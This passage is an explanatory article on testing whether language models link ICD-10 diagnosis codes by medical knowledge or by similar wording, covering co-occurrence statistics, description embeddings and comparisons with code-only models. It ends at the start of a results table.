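# Do language models link diagnoses by medical knowledge or by similar wording?

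## Disease codes, their descriptions and the competing explanations

Diagnosis-to-diagnosis prediction means using one or more of a patient's diagnoses to predict which others the patient has or will get. Doctors do this informally, for instance when they check the kidneys of someone with long-standing diabetes. Software does it with diagnosis codes, the short standard labels hospitals use to record diseases. Older programs learned which codes go together by counting them in patient records. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learned from enormous amounts of text instead. Even so, when given the code for type 2 diabetes, they readily list high blood pressure, kidney disease and other conditions that plausibly accompany it.

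A model can list related diseases well without showing how it linked them. It may have learned from medical writing that the diseases are related. Or it may be matching words, because every code has an official description and related diseases tend to have similar descriptions. Ermilova, Kornilov and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Interconnections Between Diseases*, raised this doubt about the codes that most hospitals use. The distinction matters most where wording is a poor guide to which diseases are related. A model that matched words would miss a complication that appears in another organ under another name, and it would link diseases that merely sound alike.

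### How ICD-10 arranges and names diseases

The codes come from the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10). The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes ICD-10 and describes its structure in a 2016 instruction manual. Its 22 chapters are divided into blocks of three-character categories, and most categories are divided into up to ten four-character subcategories. Each code is a letter followed by digits, with a point before the fourth character.

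Type 2 diabetes shows how the levels nest. In the online copy from Britain's NHS, *Chapter IV Endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases* runs from E00 to E90. The chapter contains a block for diabetes mellitus, E10 to E14. That block contains the category E11, "Type 2 diabetes mellitus", which includes the subcategory E11.2, for diabetes with renal complications. National editions can add more specific codes, such as the American E11.22 for diabetic chronic kidney disease.

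The ICD hierarchy only partly reflects how diseases are related. WHO calls the ICD a practical classification, full of compromises between sorting by cause, by place in the body and by circumstances of onset. Some chapters cover a body system and others cover a special group such as tumours, and where there is doubt the special group takes priority. A disease and its consequence can therefore fall in different chapters. For example, syphilis can cause parkinsonism. A coder records the infection as A52.1, from the first chapter, and may add G22, from the sixth, for its effect on the brain. WHO marks the code for the underlying disease with a dagger and the code for its manifestation with an asterisk. Each of the 83 asterisk categories records a causal link between different branches of the hierarchy.

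A code description, the official wording attached to a code, is very short. Ermilova and colleagues found an average of 5 words, or about 40 characters, across 1,754 three-character categories. At that length, a single shared word makes two descriptions much more similar in wording. "Malignant neoplasm of trachea" and "Malignant neoplasm of thymus" share three of their four words and differ only in the organ. Some shared words have no medical content. "Other", "unspecified" and "not elsewhere classified" appear throughout the list because WHO provides leftover categories for conditions that fit nowhere else.

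Related diseases can also have descriptions that share no words. In the NHS's *Chapter XIV Diseases of the genitourinary system*, N17 is "Acute renal failure" and N18 is "Chronic kidney disease". They are in the same block and concern the same organ, but the two descriptions have no word in common, although the NHS also gives "chronic renal failure" as a name for N18. Lexical overlap, the share of words or word pieces that two descriptions have in common, would miss this connection. Textual similarity includes lexical overlap but also subtler kinds of likeness, such as "renal" and "kidney" meaning nearly the same thing. A model can learn this synonym without learning which diseases accompany kidney failure.

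### Three forms of the task

The most direct method is to ask a chat model. Ermilova and colleagues gave the model a category with its description, asked which other categories the same patient's record was likely to contain, and required a comment and a list of codes in reply. Asking one question per category keeps the job manageable, since the 1,754 categories form about 1.5 million pairs and the team estimated that asking about each pair separately would take more than three weeks. However, the model receives the code and description together, so it can draw on either, and the resulting list doesn't include degrees of confidence.

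Researchers can also skip the question and read disease links off the model's embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, by which a model represents a text or a code. The usual way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Every pair of codes gets a score, but the score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show that diabetes leads to kidney disease and not the reverse. The model is also given only descriptions of diseases, not questions about patients. Two descriptions may score high because the diseases co-occur, because the same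 kind of specialist treats them, or because both begin with "Malignant neoplasm of".

Prediction from a patient's history is the form closest to clinical use. The model gets the diagnoses so far, in order, and estimates which will come next. Ermilova and colleagues mention BEHRT, Med-BERT and Delphi-2M as models that work on patient histories. Delphi-2M learned from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and predicts more than 1,000 diseases. Med-BERT is a code-only model, meaning that it learned from sequences of codes in patient records, without their descriptions. This makes it a useful control, since it cannot match wording. A chat model can attempt the same task if somebody writes the history into the prompt, but it could then match the wording of the diagnoses.

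A common source of such histories is MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a family of public datasets that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed from hospital records. In the latest one, MIMIC-IV, Ermilova and colleagues counted 223,291 patients, with a median of 13 codes and one admission per patient. The dataset does not include healthy people. A median of one admission also means that at least half the patients have no later admission to predict, so their records can show which diagnoses occur together but little about which comes first.

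To grade a model's scores against a set of true links, researchers often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of true links found against the share of unlinked pairs wrongly called links, as the cut-off for calling a pair linked changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen linked pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unlinked pair. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two linked pairs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unlinked pairs score 0.6 and 0.2. The linked pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC measures how well a model ranks pairs but doesn't explain the ranking. A method that only counted shared words would also score above 0.5 if linked diseases tend to have similar names.

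### Five explanations for a correct answer

The simplest possible explanation is lexical overlap. If it is correct, the model will link codes whose descriptions share words, whatever the diseases are, and rewording the descriptions will change the links.

The model may also link diagnoses because they are close in the ICD hierarchy. It may have learned which codes belong to the same chapter or block, perhaps from the many copies of the classification on the web, and may name neighbouring codes. Its answers would then rarely come from a different chapter. They would also stay the same if the wording changed, as long as the code stayed in the prompt.

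The code string itself is a still cruder cue. C33 and C34 differ in one digit, and a model that reads text in small pieces may treat them as alike for that reason alone. Codes that look similar are mostly close in the hierarchy too, because the first letter usually indicates the chapter, but there are exceptions. The eye and ear chapters both use the letter H, so H59 and H60 are consecutive codes for different organs. Tumour codes start with either C or D, so invasive lung cancer and early, non-invasive lung cancer have codes with different first letters.

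Some older evidence suggests that models can place a code in the right ICD chapter without knowing which disease it stands for. *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?* (Lee and Lindsey, 2024) tested eight models in January 2024. Five of them, including GPT-4, named the right chapter every time. The models did much worse at naming individual codes, and worse still when the codes came in random order rather than in sequence, which suggests that neighbouring codes had helped. The test also included fake codes, some made by altering the last character of a real one. GPT-4 gave no disease for about 36% of the fakes, while the other seven models made up a disease for every one. All eight models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the distinction between knowing a code's chapter and knowing its disease is still useful.

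The remaining two explanations are what people mean by "medical knowledge". Associational knowledge is knowing that two diseases occur together without knowing why. A model could get it from case reports, textbooks and research abstracts. Mechanistic knowledge is knowing how one disease causes or worsens another, or how the two share a cause. Both kinds are about the diseases rather than their labels, so either would let a model link diagnoses even when the wording changes. A list of likely codes doesn't show which kind the model used.

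Knowing that two diseases often occur together and knowing how one causes the other lead to different predictions when circumstances change. High blood pressure and prostate cancer often appear in the same record because both are common in older men, but treating the blood pressure does not prevent the cancer. Diabetes, however, can cause kidney disease, because years of high blood sugar damage the small vessels through which the kidney filters blood. Someone who knows this expects more kidney disease after twenty years of poorly controlled diabetes than after two months, and expects good control to help. The association alone gives no reason to expect either. This difference hardly matters for a patient who resembles the average record, but it can matter a great deal for an unusual one. Asking a model to explain itself does not settle which kind of knowledge it used, since it can reproduce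 a textbook account of the mechanism whether or not that account played any part in choosing the codes.

The five explanations can all be partly true of the same model. What makes them testable is that they disagree about particular pairs:

| If the model relies on... | E11 and N18 (type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease) | E11 and E23.2 (type 2 diabetes, diabetes insipidus) | C33 and C34 (cancers of windpipe and lung) |
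|---|---|---|---|
| lexical overlap | no link | link | strong link |
| closeness in the hierarchy | no link: different chapters | weak link: same chapter, different blocks | strong link: same block |
| resemblance of code strings | no link | weak link: same first letter | strong link |
| associational knowledge | link | no link, if the model has learned which diseases co-occur and not merely which names do | link |
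| mechanistic knowledge | link, from diabetes to kidney | no link | link, through adjoining organs |

### Why true links and shared words coincide

The last column of the table shows the usual situation. In the NHS's *Chapter II*, C33 is "Malignant neoplasm of trachea" and C34 is "Malignant neoplasm of bronchus and lung". They share their opening words, their block and nearly their whole code. The body parts are also connected. The windpipe splits into two large airways that run into the lungs, according to *ICD-Code C33*, a page for patients on Germany's national health portal. A model could link the two codes for any of the five reasons, so this pair can't help tell the reasons apart.

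Related diagnoses generally have similar descriptions because WHO set out to group related conditions, and diseases in the same group get names built on the same pattern. When Ermilova and colleagues plotted the embeddings of Med-BERT, the codes formed clusters that closely matched the ICD chapters, although the model had never seen a description. So answers that follow the chapters don't prove that a model is relying on the wording of the descriptions. Coding rules also affect which codes appear together. The code for type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar, E11.65, makes a separate code for high blood sugar redundant, so the two may rarely appear together in records for reasons unrelated to the body.

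Telling the two explanations apart requires pairs of diagnoses for which wording and medical knowledge predict different answers. Type 2 diabetes (E11) and chronic kidney disease (N18) are such a pair, because they share no words and belong to different chapters but are linked by a known mechanism. If a model given E11 names N18, neither shared words nor similar codes can explain the link. This would not show that the model understands kidneys, however, because the link is also written into the classification. The NHS lists "Diabetic nephropathy", kidney disease caused by diabetes, under the renal subdivision of E11. In the American edition, coders must list the code for any diabetic chronic kidney disease before N18, as AAPC's *ICD-10-CM Code for Chronic kidney disease (CKD) N18* shows. A model could have memorised that rule, which would count as associational knowledge at best.

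Type 2 diabetes and diabetes insipidus are a decoy pair, meaning that their descriptions share words but the diseases are not clinically linked. In type 2 diabetes, there is too much sugar in the blood. In the form of diabetes insipidus coded E23.2, the body makes too little of a hormone that regulates water, and the patient urinates constantly. The diseases share the word "diabetes" because they have this symptom in common. In *ICD-Code E23.2*, a text for Germany's Federal Ministry of Health, the non-profit organisation Was hab' ich? tells patients that their disease "has nothing to do with diabetes". This is correct, but it also puts the two names side by side. A model that learned only which disease names appear near each other could pick up a false link from such a sentence, even if the names had no words in common. A wrong answer on a decoy pair is therefore evidence against medical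 knowledge, but it does not prove that similar wording caused the error.

The codes for decoy pairs also need to be chosen carefully, because one form of diabetes insipidus is caused by a fault in the kidney and has its own code, N25.1, in the same chapter as chronic kidney disease. The examples also change with the level of the hierarchy. The directory entry *E23.2* places diabetes insipidus under the category E23, "Hypofunction and other disorders of the pituitary gland". Ermilova and colleagues, like many who work with patient records, shorten every code to its first three characters. This leaves E23, whose description doesn't contain the word "diabetes", so it no longer works as a decoy. Shortening the codes helps the researcher in the kidney example, because the description of E11.22 shares the words "chronic kidney disease" with N18, but the description of E11 contains none of them.

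## Measuring real disease links and the likeness of descriptions

A researcher can pick a few telling pairs by hand, such as type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease, but testing a model on thousands of pairs requires scoring each pair on how strongly the diseases are linked and how alike their descriptions are. Each score can be calculated in several ways, and these disagree often enough that the choice of method can determine whether a model appears to have medical knowledge.

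### Counting patients who have both diagnoses

The usual starting point is patient records. Imagine a database of 10,000 patients, in which 2,000 have type 2 diabetes (E11), 1,500 have chronic kidney disease (N18) and 600 have both:

| | N18 | no N18 | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E11 | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| no E11 | 900 | 7,100 | 8,000 |
| total | 1,500 | 8,500 | 10,000 |

If the diagnoses were unrelated, N18 would be as common among patients with E11 as in the whole database, 15%. That would make 300 patients with both, and there are twice as many. Hidalgo, Blumm and colleagues (2009), in *A Dynamic Network Approach for the Study of Human Phenotypes*, call this ratio the relative risk. With N for all patients, N₁ and N₂ for those with each diagnosis and N₁₂ for those with both, it is

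relative risk = (N₁₂ × N) / (N₁ × N₂) = (600 × 10,000) / (2,000 × 1,500) = 2.0

Epidemiologists often use the same name for a different ratio, the risk of N18 in people with E11 divided by the risk in people without E11. Here that is 30% divided by 11.25%, or about 2.7, so it helps to check which formula a paper uses.

The odds ratio multiplies the two cells in which the diagnoses agree (both or neither) and divides by the product of the two in which they don't:

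odds ratio = (600 × 7,100) / (1,400 × 900) ≈ 3.4

Jaccard co-occurrence is the share of patients with at least one of the diagnoses who have both:

Jaccard = N₁₂ / (N₁ + N₂ − N₁₂) = 600 / 2,900 ≈ 0.21

The relative risk and the odds ratio both equal 1 when two diagnoses are unrelated, but the Jaccard index for unrelated diagnoses depends on how common they are. Two unrelated diagnoses as common as these would overlap in 300 patients and score 0.09, while two rare ones would score close to 0.

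Rare diagnoses can distort all of these measures. If two diseases have two patients each and share one of them, their relative risk is 2,500, based on a single person. Two diseases that each affect half of all patients can't score above 2, even if exactly the same people have both. Jaccard can understate the link between a rare diagnosis and a common one. If 20 patients have a rare complication that occurs only with diabetes, and all 20 are among the 2,000 patients with E11, the score is only 20/2,000, or 0.01.

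Hidalgo and colleagues showed how much the choice of measure matters, using hospital claims from 13 million Americans aged 65 or over. They drew one network of diseases from the relative risk and another from the φ-correlation, an ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables (0.21 in the example above). The relative-risk network consisted mostly of infrequent diseases, in groups that followed the ICD classification of the time fairly closely. The φ network consisted of common diseases with many connections across the classification. A model that linked diseases only because their codes are neighbours in the ICD would therefore appear to have more medical knowledge when tested against the relative-risk network than against the φ network. More recent work has not settled on one measure. The stroke study *Network Analysis–Driven Machine Learning Model for Identifying High-Cost Stroke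 Inpatients* uses another formula and cites earlier evidence that the choice can significantly change the network.

### Ruling out chance

An overlap between two diagnoses can also be luck. Fisher's exact test calculates how probable an overlap at least as large as the observed one would be if the diagnoses were unrelated. It amounts to dealing 1,500 N18 labels at random among the 10,000 patients. The probability that exactly k labels land on patients with E11 is

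P(k) = choose(2,000, k) × choose(8,000, 1,500 − k) / choose(10,000, 1,500)

where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. Adding up P(k) from 600 upwards gives the p-value. Random dealing would nearly always put between 255 and 345 labels on patients with E11, so luck cannot explain 600.

A significant result is weaker evidence when researchers repeat the test for every pair. With about 1.5 million pairs of ICD-10 categories, chance alone could produce more than 75,000 false links at the usual cut-off of 0.05. A common correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, aims to ensure that, on average, no more than 5% of the accepted links are false. It sorts the p-values of all m pairs from smallest to largest and gives the k-th one a limit of 0.05 × k/m. It then finds the last pair whose p-value is within its limit and accepts that pair and every pair before it. With five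 pairs and p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.6, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure accepts the first three pairs but not the fourth, although 0.045 would have counted as significant on its own.

Ermilova and colleagues applied Fisher's test with this correction to the MIMIC-IV hospital records. They counted how many patients received one diagnosis before another, so each pair had two possible directions. Only 138 of roughly three million possible links were significant. One likely reason is that many patients had only one admission. A pair missing from such a short list may still be linked, so a researcher who treated missing pairs as unlinked would mark many correct answers as wrong.

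In a very large database, by contrast, even a weak association can be statistically significant. An overlap 2% above the expected number would not be significant among 10,000 patients but would be highly significant among ten million. A small p-value shows that an association is probably not due to chance, but it doesn't measure how strong or medically important the association is.

### Associations that come from age, admission or coding

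Age alone can make unrelated diseases look connected. For example, a database might hold 5,000 younger and 5,000 older patients, with two unrelated diseases that each affect 2% of the younger group and 20% of the older one. If the diseases occur independently within each group, 2 younger patients and 200 older ones will have both. In the combined database, each disease has 1,100 patients, so 121 would be expected to have both by chance, but 202 do. The resulting relative risk of 1.67 is slightly higher than the 1.61 that Hidalgo and colleagues report for type 2 diabetes and ischaemic heart disease, which is a well-established link.

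Age has a large effect in real records too. *Identifying multi-resolution clusters of diseases in ten million patients with multimorbidity* (Beaney, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.5 million adults in England who had at least two of 212 long-term conditions. It used a statistical method that summarises a table of co-occurrences along a few dimensions. The first dimension, which largely reflected age and the number of conditions a person had, accounted for 58.3% of the variation, and the second for only 5.5%. A model could therefore agree quite well with raw co-occurrence just by linking diseases that are common in old age. Calculating the measures separately within age groups removes most of this effect. Shared risk factors are harder to remove because records often lack them. For example, smoking causes both emphysema and bladder cancer, but many records contain little information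 about how much a person smoked.

Hospital samples also distort the counts because they include only people who were admitted. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, 1,000 have gallstones, 1,000 have a broken hip and 100 have both, as chance predicts. If the hospital admits everyone with at least one of these conditions, and no one else, it has 1,900 patients. Among them, chance would predict 526 with both, so the relative risk drops from 1 to 0.19, as if gallstones protected against broken hips. Real admission is less strict, so the distortion is milder, but the patients in MIMIC-IV, many of them in intensive care, are also a selected group. The claims data of Hidalgo and colleagues likewise leave out anyone who saw a doctor without a hospital stay, and contain little about pregnancy or many infections.

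Coding rules can require or forbid recording two diagnoses together. In American records, some of the 600 patients in the invented example would have both codes because the rule for diabetic kidney disease requires coders to record them together. The American edition also has notes that forbid certain pairs, such as E11 with gestational diabetes, so two closely related diagnoses may almost never appear in the same admission. Old records complicate the measurement further. Ermilova and colleagues had to convert many diagnoses from the previous revision of the ICD, where Hidalgo and colleagues counted 33 detailed codes for hypertension alone.

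Some teams discard unreliable entries. *KEEP* (Elhussein, Meddeb and colleagues, 2025) counted a patient as having a disease only if the code appeared at least twice in the record. *Automated Hierarchical Graph Construction for Multi-source Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) dropped codes that occurred fewer than 5,000 times in one American health system and fewer than 1,000 times in another. Both steps reduce noise, but the second also removes rare diseases, for which medical knowledge would be most useful because there are few patients to count.

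### Doctors, knowledge graphs and code-only models as standards

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking doctors how related two concepts are. In *Biomedical Concept Relatedness*, Schulz, Levy-Kramer and colleagues (2020) built EHR-RelB, a set of 3,630 pairs of medical concepts, from British general-practice records. They took pairs that often appeared in the same patient's record and, for variety, limited each concept to its six most frequent partners. Three experienced doctors then rated each pair from 0 to 3. A 0 means the concepts are unrelated, and a 1 means they correlate but may have no established link. A 2 means they have a strong medical relation, such as nausea leading to vomiting. A 3 means they always occur together or one cannot happen without the other.

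The ratings remove much of the error in raw counts, since a doctor can recognise two common diseases of old age as unrelated. They are less useful for separating kinds of knowledge. A rating of 2 covers both a disease that causes another and an "established link" of any kind, so a high score doesn't show that a mechanism exists. Only 13% of the pairs match one disease with another, which leaves fewer than 500 for diagnosis-to-diagnosis prediction. Many of the others involve symptoms or other findings. The doctors also disagreed fairly often, with an agreement score of 0.59 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

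Beaney and colleagues took a narrower approach. Three of them, all with clinical backgrounds, listed 253 pairs of diseases with well-known links, using the *British Medical Journal*'s Best Practice guidelines. The listed links are reliable, but the study's 212 conditions form more than 22,000 pairs, and nobody confirmed that the other pairs are unlinked.

A knowledge graph stores relationships instead of ratings. PrimeKG, which Harvard researchers assembled from existing biomedical databases, connects diseases with genes, drugs, symptoms and other diseases. It can show why two diseases are linked, for instance through a gene involved in both. It therefore comes closer to mechanistic knowledge than the other standards, and it does not depend on which patients were in hospital. However, its connections can mean very different things. Some only record that one disease is a kind of another, so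 a test that counts them as disease links will reward a model for knowing the classification. A missing connection may mean that two diseases are unrelated, or only that the graph's sources did not record a link. Researchers also have to match the graph's disease names to ICD codes, and matching them by wording would introduce lexical overlap into a standard meant to be independent of it.

Language models can also be compared with code-only models, which learn from patient records, as the simple counts do, but can use a patient's whole history instead of two codes at a time. Med-BERT treats a patient's codes like the words of a sentence. Ermilova and colleagues trained a similar small model by hiding 15% of the codes in each record and having it fill them in. It predicted the right code about 30% of the time in records kept aside for testing.

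*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes another example, Delphi-2M. Its developers trained it on data from 400,000 UK Biobank participants and tested it, without adjustment, on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark. It predicted disease rates about as accurately as existing models built for single diseases. A pattern that holds in both countries is less likely to be one health system's coding habit. The Danish test doesn't rule out bias, though, and the developers found biases that the model had learned from its training data.

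Code-only models can't link diagnoses by similar wording, but age, admission and coding distort their links just as they distort the simple counts. Their embeddings can also be misread, because codes that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings even if they rarely appear together. For example, type 1 and type 2 diabetes share many complications, so their embeddings may be close even though few patients have both.

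### Counting shared words

Likeness of wording is easier to measure than likeness of diseases. The simplest measure is word-level Jaccard, which applies the earlier formula to words instead of patients: the number of words two descriptions share, divided by the number of different words in both together. Researchers usually ignore function words such as "of" and "in". "Type 2 diabetes mellitus" then has four words, and comparing it with four other descriptions gives:

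| E11 compared with | Shared words | Different words in all | Word-level Jaccard | Clinically linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O24, "Diabetes mellitus in pregnancy" | diabetes, mellitus | 5 | 2/5 | yes, gestational diabetes raises the later risk of type 2 |
| E23.2, "Diabetes insipidus" | diabetes | 5 | 1/5 | no |
| N18, "Chronic kidney disease" | none | 7 | 0 | yes |
| K35, "Acute appendicitis" | none | 6 | 0 | no |

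The measure ranks one linked pair highest and the other lowest, tied with the appendicitis pair. A model that ranked diagnoses this way would put diabetes insipidus ahead of chronic kidney disease, so these four pairs make a useful small test.

Word-level Jaccard misses synonyms such as "renal" and "kidney", and it gives "other" as much weight as "diabetes". The usual remedy for the second problem is to weight each word by its rarity in the whole list of descriptions. Shin and Kim (2026) use a weighted overlap of this kind in *GLoC-EHR*, a language model that answers questions about hospital records, to check whether the evidence the model cites is in the record. They accept a match at 0.55 or above, provided that details such as negation also agree. Weighting does not help with synonyms, so researchers use embeddings for those.

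### Why nearly all descriptions look alike to a language model

To embed a description, a researcher feeds it to a language model and takes the internal numbers for each word piece, usually from the last layer. Averaging these gives one embedding for the whole description. The textual similarity of two descriptions is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

Raw cosines are often misleadingly high. Ermilova and colleagues obtained an average of about 0.8 from text-based embeddings of ICD descriptions. Most of the 1.5 million pairs come from different chapters and have no medical term in common, so the explanation the researchers suggest, that diseases in the same chapter share terminology, can hardly be the main one.

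A better explanation is that the embeddings share a large component unrelated to the particular disease. For example, the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1) differ only in their second number, and their cosine is 0.98 because the first number is much larger. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1.

Shin and Kim measured this effect in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, by embedding 20,561 descriptions of diagnoses, drugs, laboratory tests and other entries in hospital records. The average cosine between two descriptions was 0.89. Although each embedding had 2,048 numbers, the set varied about as much as if it had only 70 independent ones. They corrected this by "whitening" the embeddings:

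z = (Σ + εI)^(−1/2) (b − μ)

Here b is the raw embedding and μ is the average over all descriptions. The matrix Σ describes how the embedding values vary together, and the small term εI keeps the calculation stable. Subtracting μ removes the common component, and the matrix evens out the remaining directions so that a few don't dominate. Shin and Kim then scaled each result to length 1. Afterwards, unrelated concepts had an average cosine of 0, while variants of the same concept still had 0.94.

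Depending on the model, a cosine of 0.85 may therefore mean that two descriptions are close or that they are less alike than average. In Ermilova and colleagues' comparison, the average cosine was 0.6 for Med-BERT and 0.2 for BioClinicalBERT, a language model trained on clinical notes. A cut-off chosen for one model would be meaningless for another. It is safer to compare a pair with random pairs from the same model, or to use only the order of the scores.

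### What description embeddings capture

Shin and Kim also checked which part of a description determines its position. They took the 6,952 entries with a qualifier, such as a "low" result for a blood test or "short" exposure to a drug, and found the nearest neighbour of each among all entries. The neighbour could be a variant of the same concept, such as a high result on the same test, or a different concept with the same qualifier, such as a low result on another test. After whitening, the nearest neighbour was a variant for 98.4% of the entries that had one. Averaging the raw embeddings of the word pieces, without running them through the model's layers, gave 75.3%. So the model does more than average word pieces, and it gives the main concept more weight than the qualifier.

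Two details complicate this good result. Low sodium in the blood landed next to high sodium, although the two need different treatment, so closeness here reflects a shared subject rather than shared consequences. Also, 31.9% of all entries still had a different concept with the same qualifier as their nearest neighbour. Nearly the same proportion, 31.5%, had no variant to find, which implies that entries without one nearly always landed beside an entry with the same qualifier. Some of these matches would occur by chance, since the drug entries had only two lengths of exposure. The test covered drugs and laboratory results, so it offers only a hint about diagnoses, where phrases such as "malignant neoplasm of" might act as the qualifier.

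The evidence that embeddings reflect the classification is clearer for diagnoses. Kane, King and colleagues (2023), in *A compressed large language model embedding dataset of ICD 10 CM descriptions*, embedded the descriptions of American diagnosis codes with BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical literature. They compressed each embedding to 1,000 numbers and trained a small program to predict which of 22 broad categories the code belonged to. It was right for 96% of the codes kept aside for testing, and for 81.5% when each embedding was compressed to only 10 numbers. The embeddings therefore reflect the category as well as the wording, so a high cosine similarity between two of them can't show whether the model links the diagnoses by medical knowledge or by similar wording.

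An embedding can place a diagnosis in the right chapter without capturing which diseases are linked. Wang and colleagues tested embeddings on pairs of diagnoses labelled either as similar, such as fine-grained variants of one disease, or as related in some other way. An embedding built only from descriptions distinguished similar pairs from random ones with an AUROC of 0.915, but related pairs with only 0.773. An embedding built from co-occurrence in patient records scored about the same on similar pairs (0.914) and modestly better on related pairs (0.805). The description embedding had an advantage, however, because its developers had trained the underlying language model on pairs from the same medical thesaurus that supplied some of the labels.

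Doctors' ratings come in degrees, so comparing them with embeddings takes a correlation. Spearman correlation ranks the pairs by each score and compares the ranks. Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Suppose four pairs have cosines of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.88, and average ratings of 3, 1, 2 and 0. The two middle pairs have swapped places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. It makes no difference that all the cosines are bunched together near 0.9, which is why the measure suits raw embeddings.

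Schulz and colleagues tested 13 biomedical word embeddings on EHR-RelB in 2020. The correlations with the doctors' ratings ranged from 0.33 to 0.49, depending on the embedding and the similarity formula. The doctor who agreed most with the average of the others reached 0.70. A crude baseline that considered only the types of concept in each pair, such as a disease and a symptom, reached 0.33, although it had the advantage of being fitted to the same ratings. These embeddings are now outdated. They gave each word one fixed position whatever its context, and 89% of the EHR-RelB concepts have more than one word, so their scores shouldn't be used to judge current models.

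KEEP allows a more direct comparison, because Elhussein and colleagues put embeddings made from descriptions beside embeddings made from the disease hierarchy, from patient records, and from both. KEEP itself combines the last two. It first gives each disease a position based on "is a" relationships, such as type 2 diabetes being a kind of diabetes. It then adjusts the positions to fit how often diseases occur together in UK Biobank, by minimising

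Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ − wᵢ⁰|²

Xᵢⱼ is the number of times diseases i and j co-occur, wᵢ and w̃ⱼ are their embeddings, and f limits the influence of very common pairs. The second term penalises moving a disease's embedding away from its starting position wᵢ⁰. Rare diseases have few co-occurrences, so they stay near their place in the hierarchy.

The team correlated the cosines of each embedding with closeness in the hierarchy and with co-occurrence in UK Biobank. They also made lists of known companions for eight conditions. A companion counted as found if its cosine with the condition was higher than 95% of those with randomly chosen diseases, so an embedding with no information would find about 5%. The last column gives the result for type 2 diabetes:

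| Embedding | Made from | Correlation with hierarchy | Correlation with co-occurrence | Companions of type 2 diabetes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioClinicalBERT | descriptions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 20% |
| BioGPT | descriptions | 0.48 | 0.25 | 36% |
| BioGPT | descriptions, with those of broader categories added | 0.67 | 0.36 | 16% |
| node2vec | hierarchy | 0.70 | 0.46 | 15% |
| GloVe | patient records | 0.55 | 0.57 | 69% |
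| KEEP | hierarchy and patient records | 0.68 | 0.62 | 79% |

The description embeddings matched the hierarchy much better than they matched co-occurrence. Part of their shortfall on co-occurrence reflects an unfair comparison, since GloVe and KEEP learned from the same UK Biobank records that served as the standard. But node2vec used no patient records, and it still correlated with co-occurrence more strongly than any language model in the comparison. In the third row, adding the names of broader categories brought BioGPT closer to the hierarchy and even to overall co-occurrence, but it found fewer than half as many of the conditions that accompany type 2 diabetes. These include diseases of the eye, nerves and kidney, which a classification by type of disease tends to put in separate categories. The language models in the comparison are small and date from 2019 to 2023, so current ones may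 do better.

The differences shrank when Elhussein and colleagues trained a program to predict complications from the embeddings. One task was to predict kidney disease in people with type 2 diabetes, 2.8% of whom were affected. Measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing would score about 0.03 and a perfect prediction 1, KEEP scored 0.36, BioGPT's plain description embeddings 0.33 and GloVe 0.32. The program could learn from the training patients which diagnoses precede kidney disease, whether or not the embeddings already placed them close to it. Good predictions from description embeddings are therefore weak evidence that the descriptions supplied medical knowledge. Replacing the embeddings with random vectors is one way to find out how much they contributed.

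## Comparing a model's stated links with patient records and with text

A researcher can score each pair of diagnoses on how often the two occur together in patient records and on how similar their descriptions are, then check which score a chat model's answers follow. Measuring accuracy alone doesn't show this. In *Can Large Language Models Enhance Predictions of Disease Progression?*, Lu and Naseem (2024) used language models to predict links in disease networks, and gave the models information about the network and retrieved text. A correct prediction could therefore come from that material or from what the model already knew.

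In October 2025, Ermilova and colleagues compared chat models' stated links with both kinds of score. They took the concern about similar wording from *LLMs-based Few-Shot Disease Predictions using EHR* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2024), but that paper does not test it. Cui, Shen and colleagues turned the codes in patient records into disease names and measured how well two GPT models predicted later illness, without removing or rewording the names.

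### Ten tables of links

Ermilova and colleagues built ten matrices from the 1,754 ICD-10 categories in the MIMIC-IV hospital records. Each matrix is a table with a row and a column for each category and a score for each pair. Each covered at least 1,646 categories, or about 1.35 million distinct pairs.

Two matrices came from counting patients, and two came from the code-only models Med-BERT and the team's own small model, trained on MIMIC-IV. Three more came from embedding the descriptions with BioClinicalBERT, BERT and Yandex Doc Search. BERT is a general language model from 2018 trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and Yandex Doc Search is a commercial embedding model for finding documents.

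The last three matrices came from the chat models DeepSeek-V3, YandexGPT-5 and Qwen-3-235B, all now more than a year old. Each model received every code with its description and listed the codes likely to occur with it. Smaller models mostly failed at this task. Mistral-7B often listed every ICD code it recognised, and several others couldn't keep to the required format. In one family of models, only the version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) kept to the format reliably. This is a minimum size for following the instructions, and may differ from the size needed to hold knowledge about the diseases.

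The team then calculated the Spearman correlation between each chat model's matrix and the other seven:

| Compared with | Made from | DeepSeek-V3 | YandexGPT-5 | Qwen-3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
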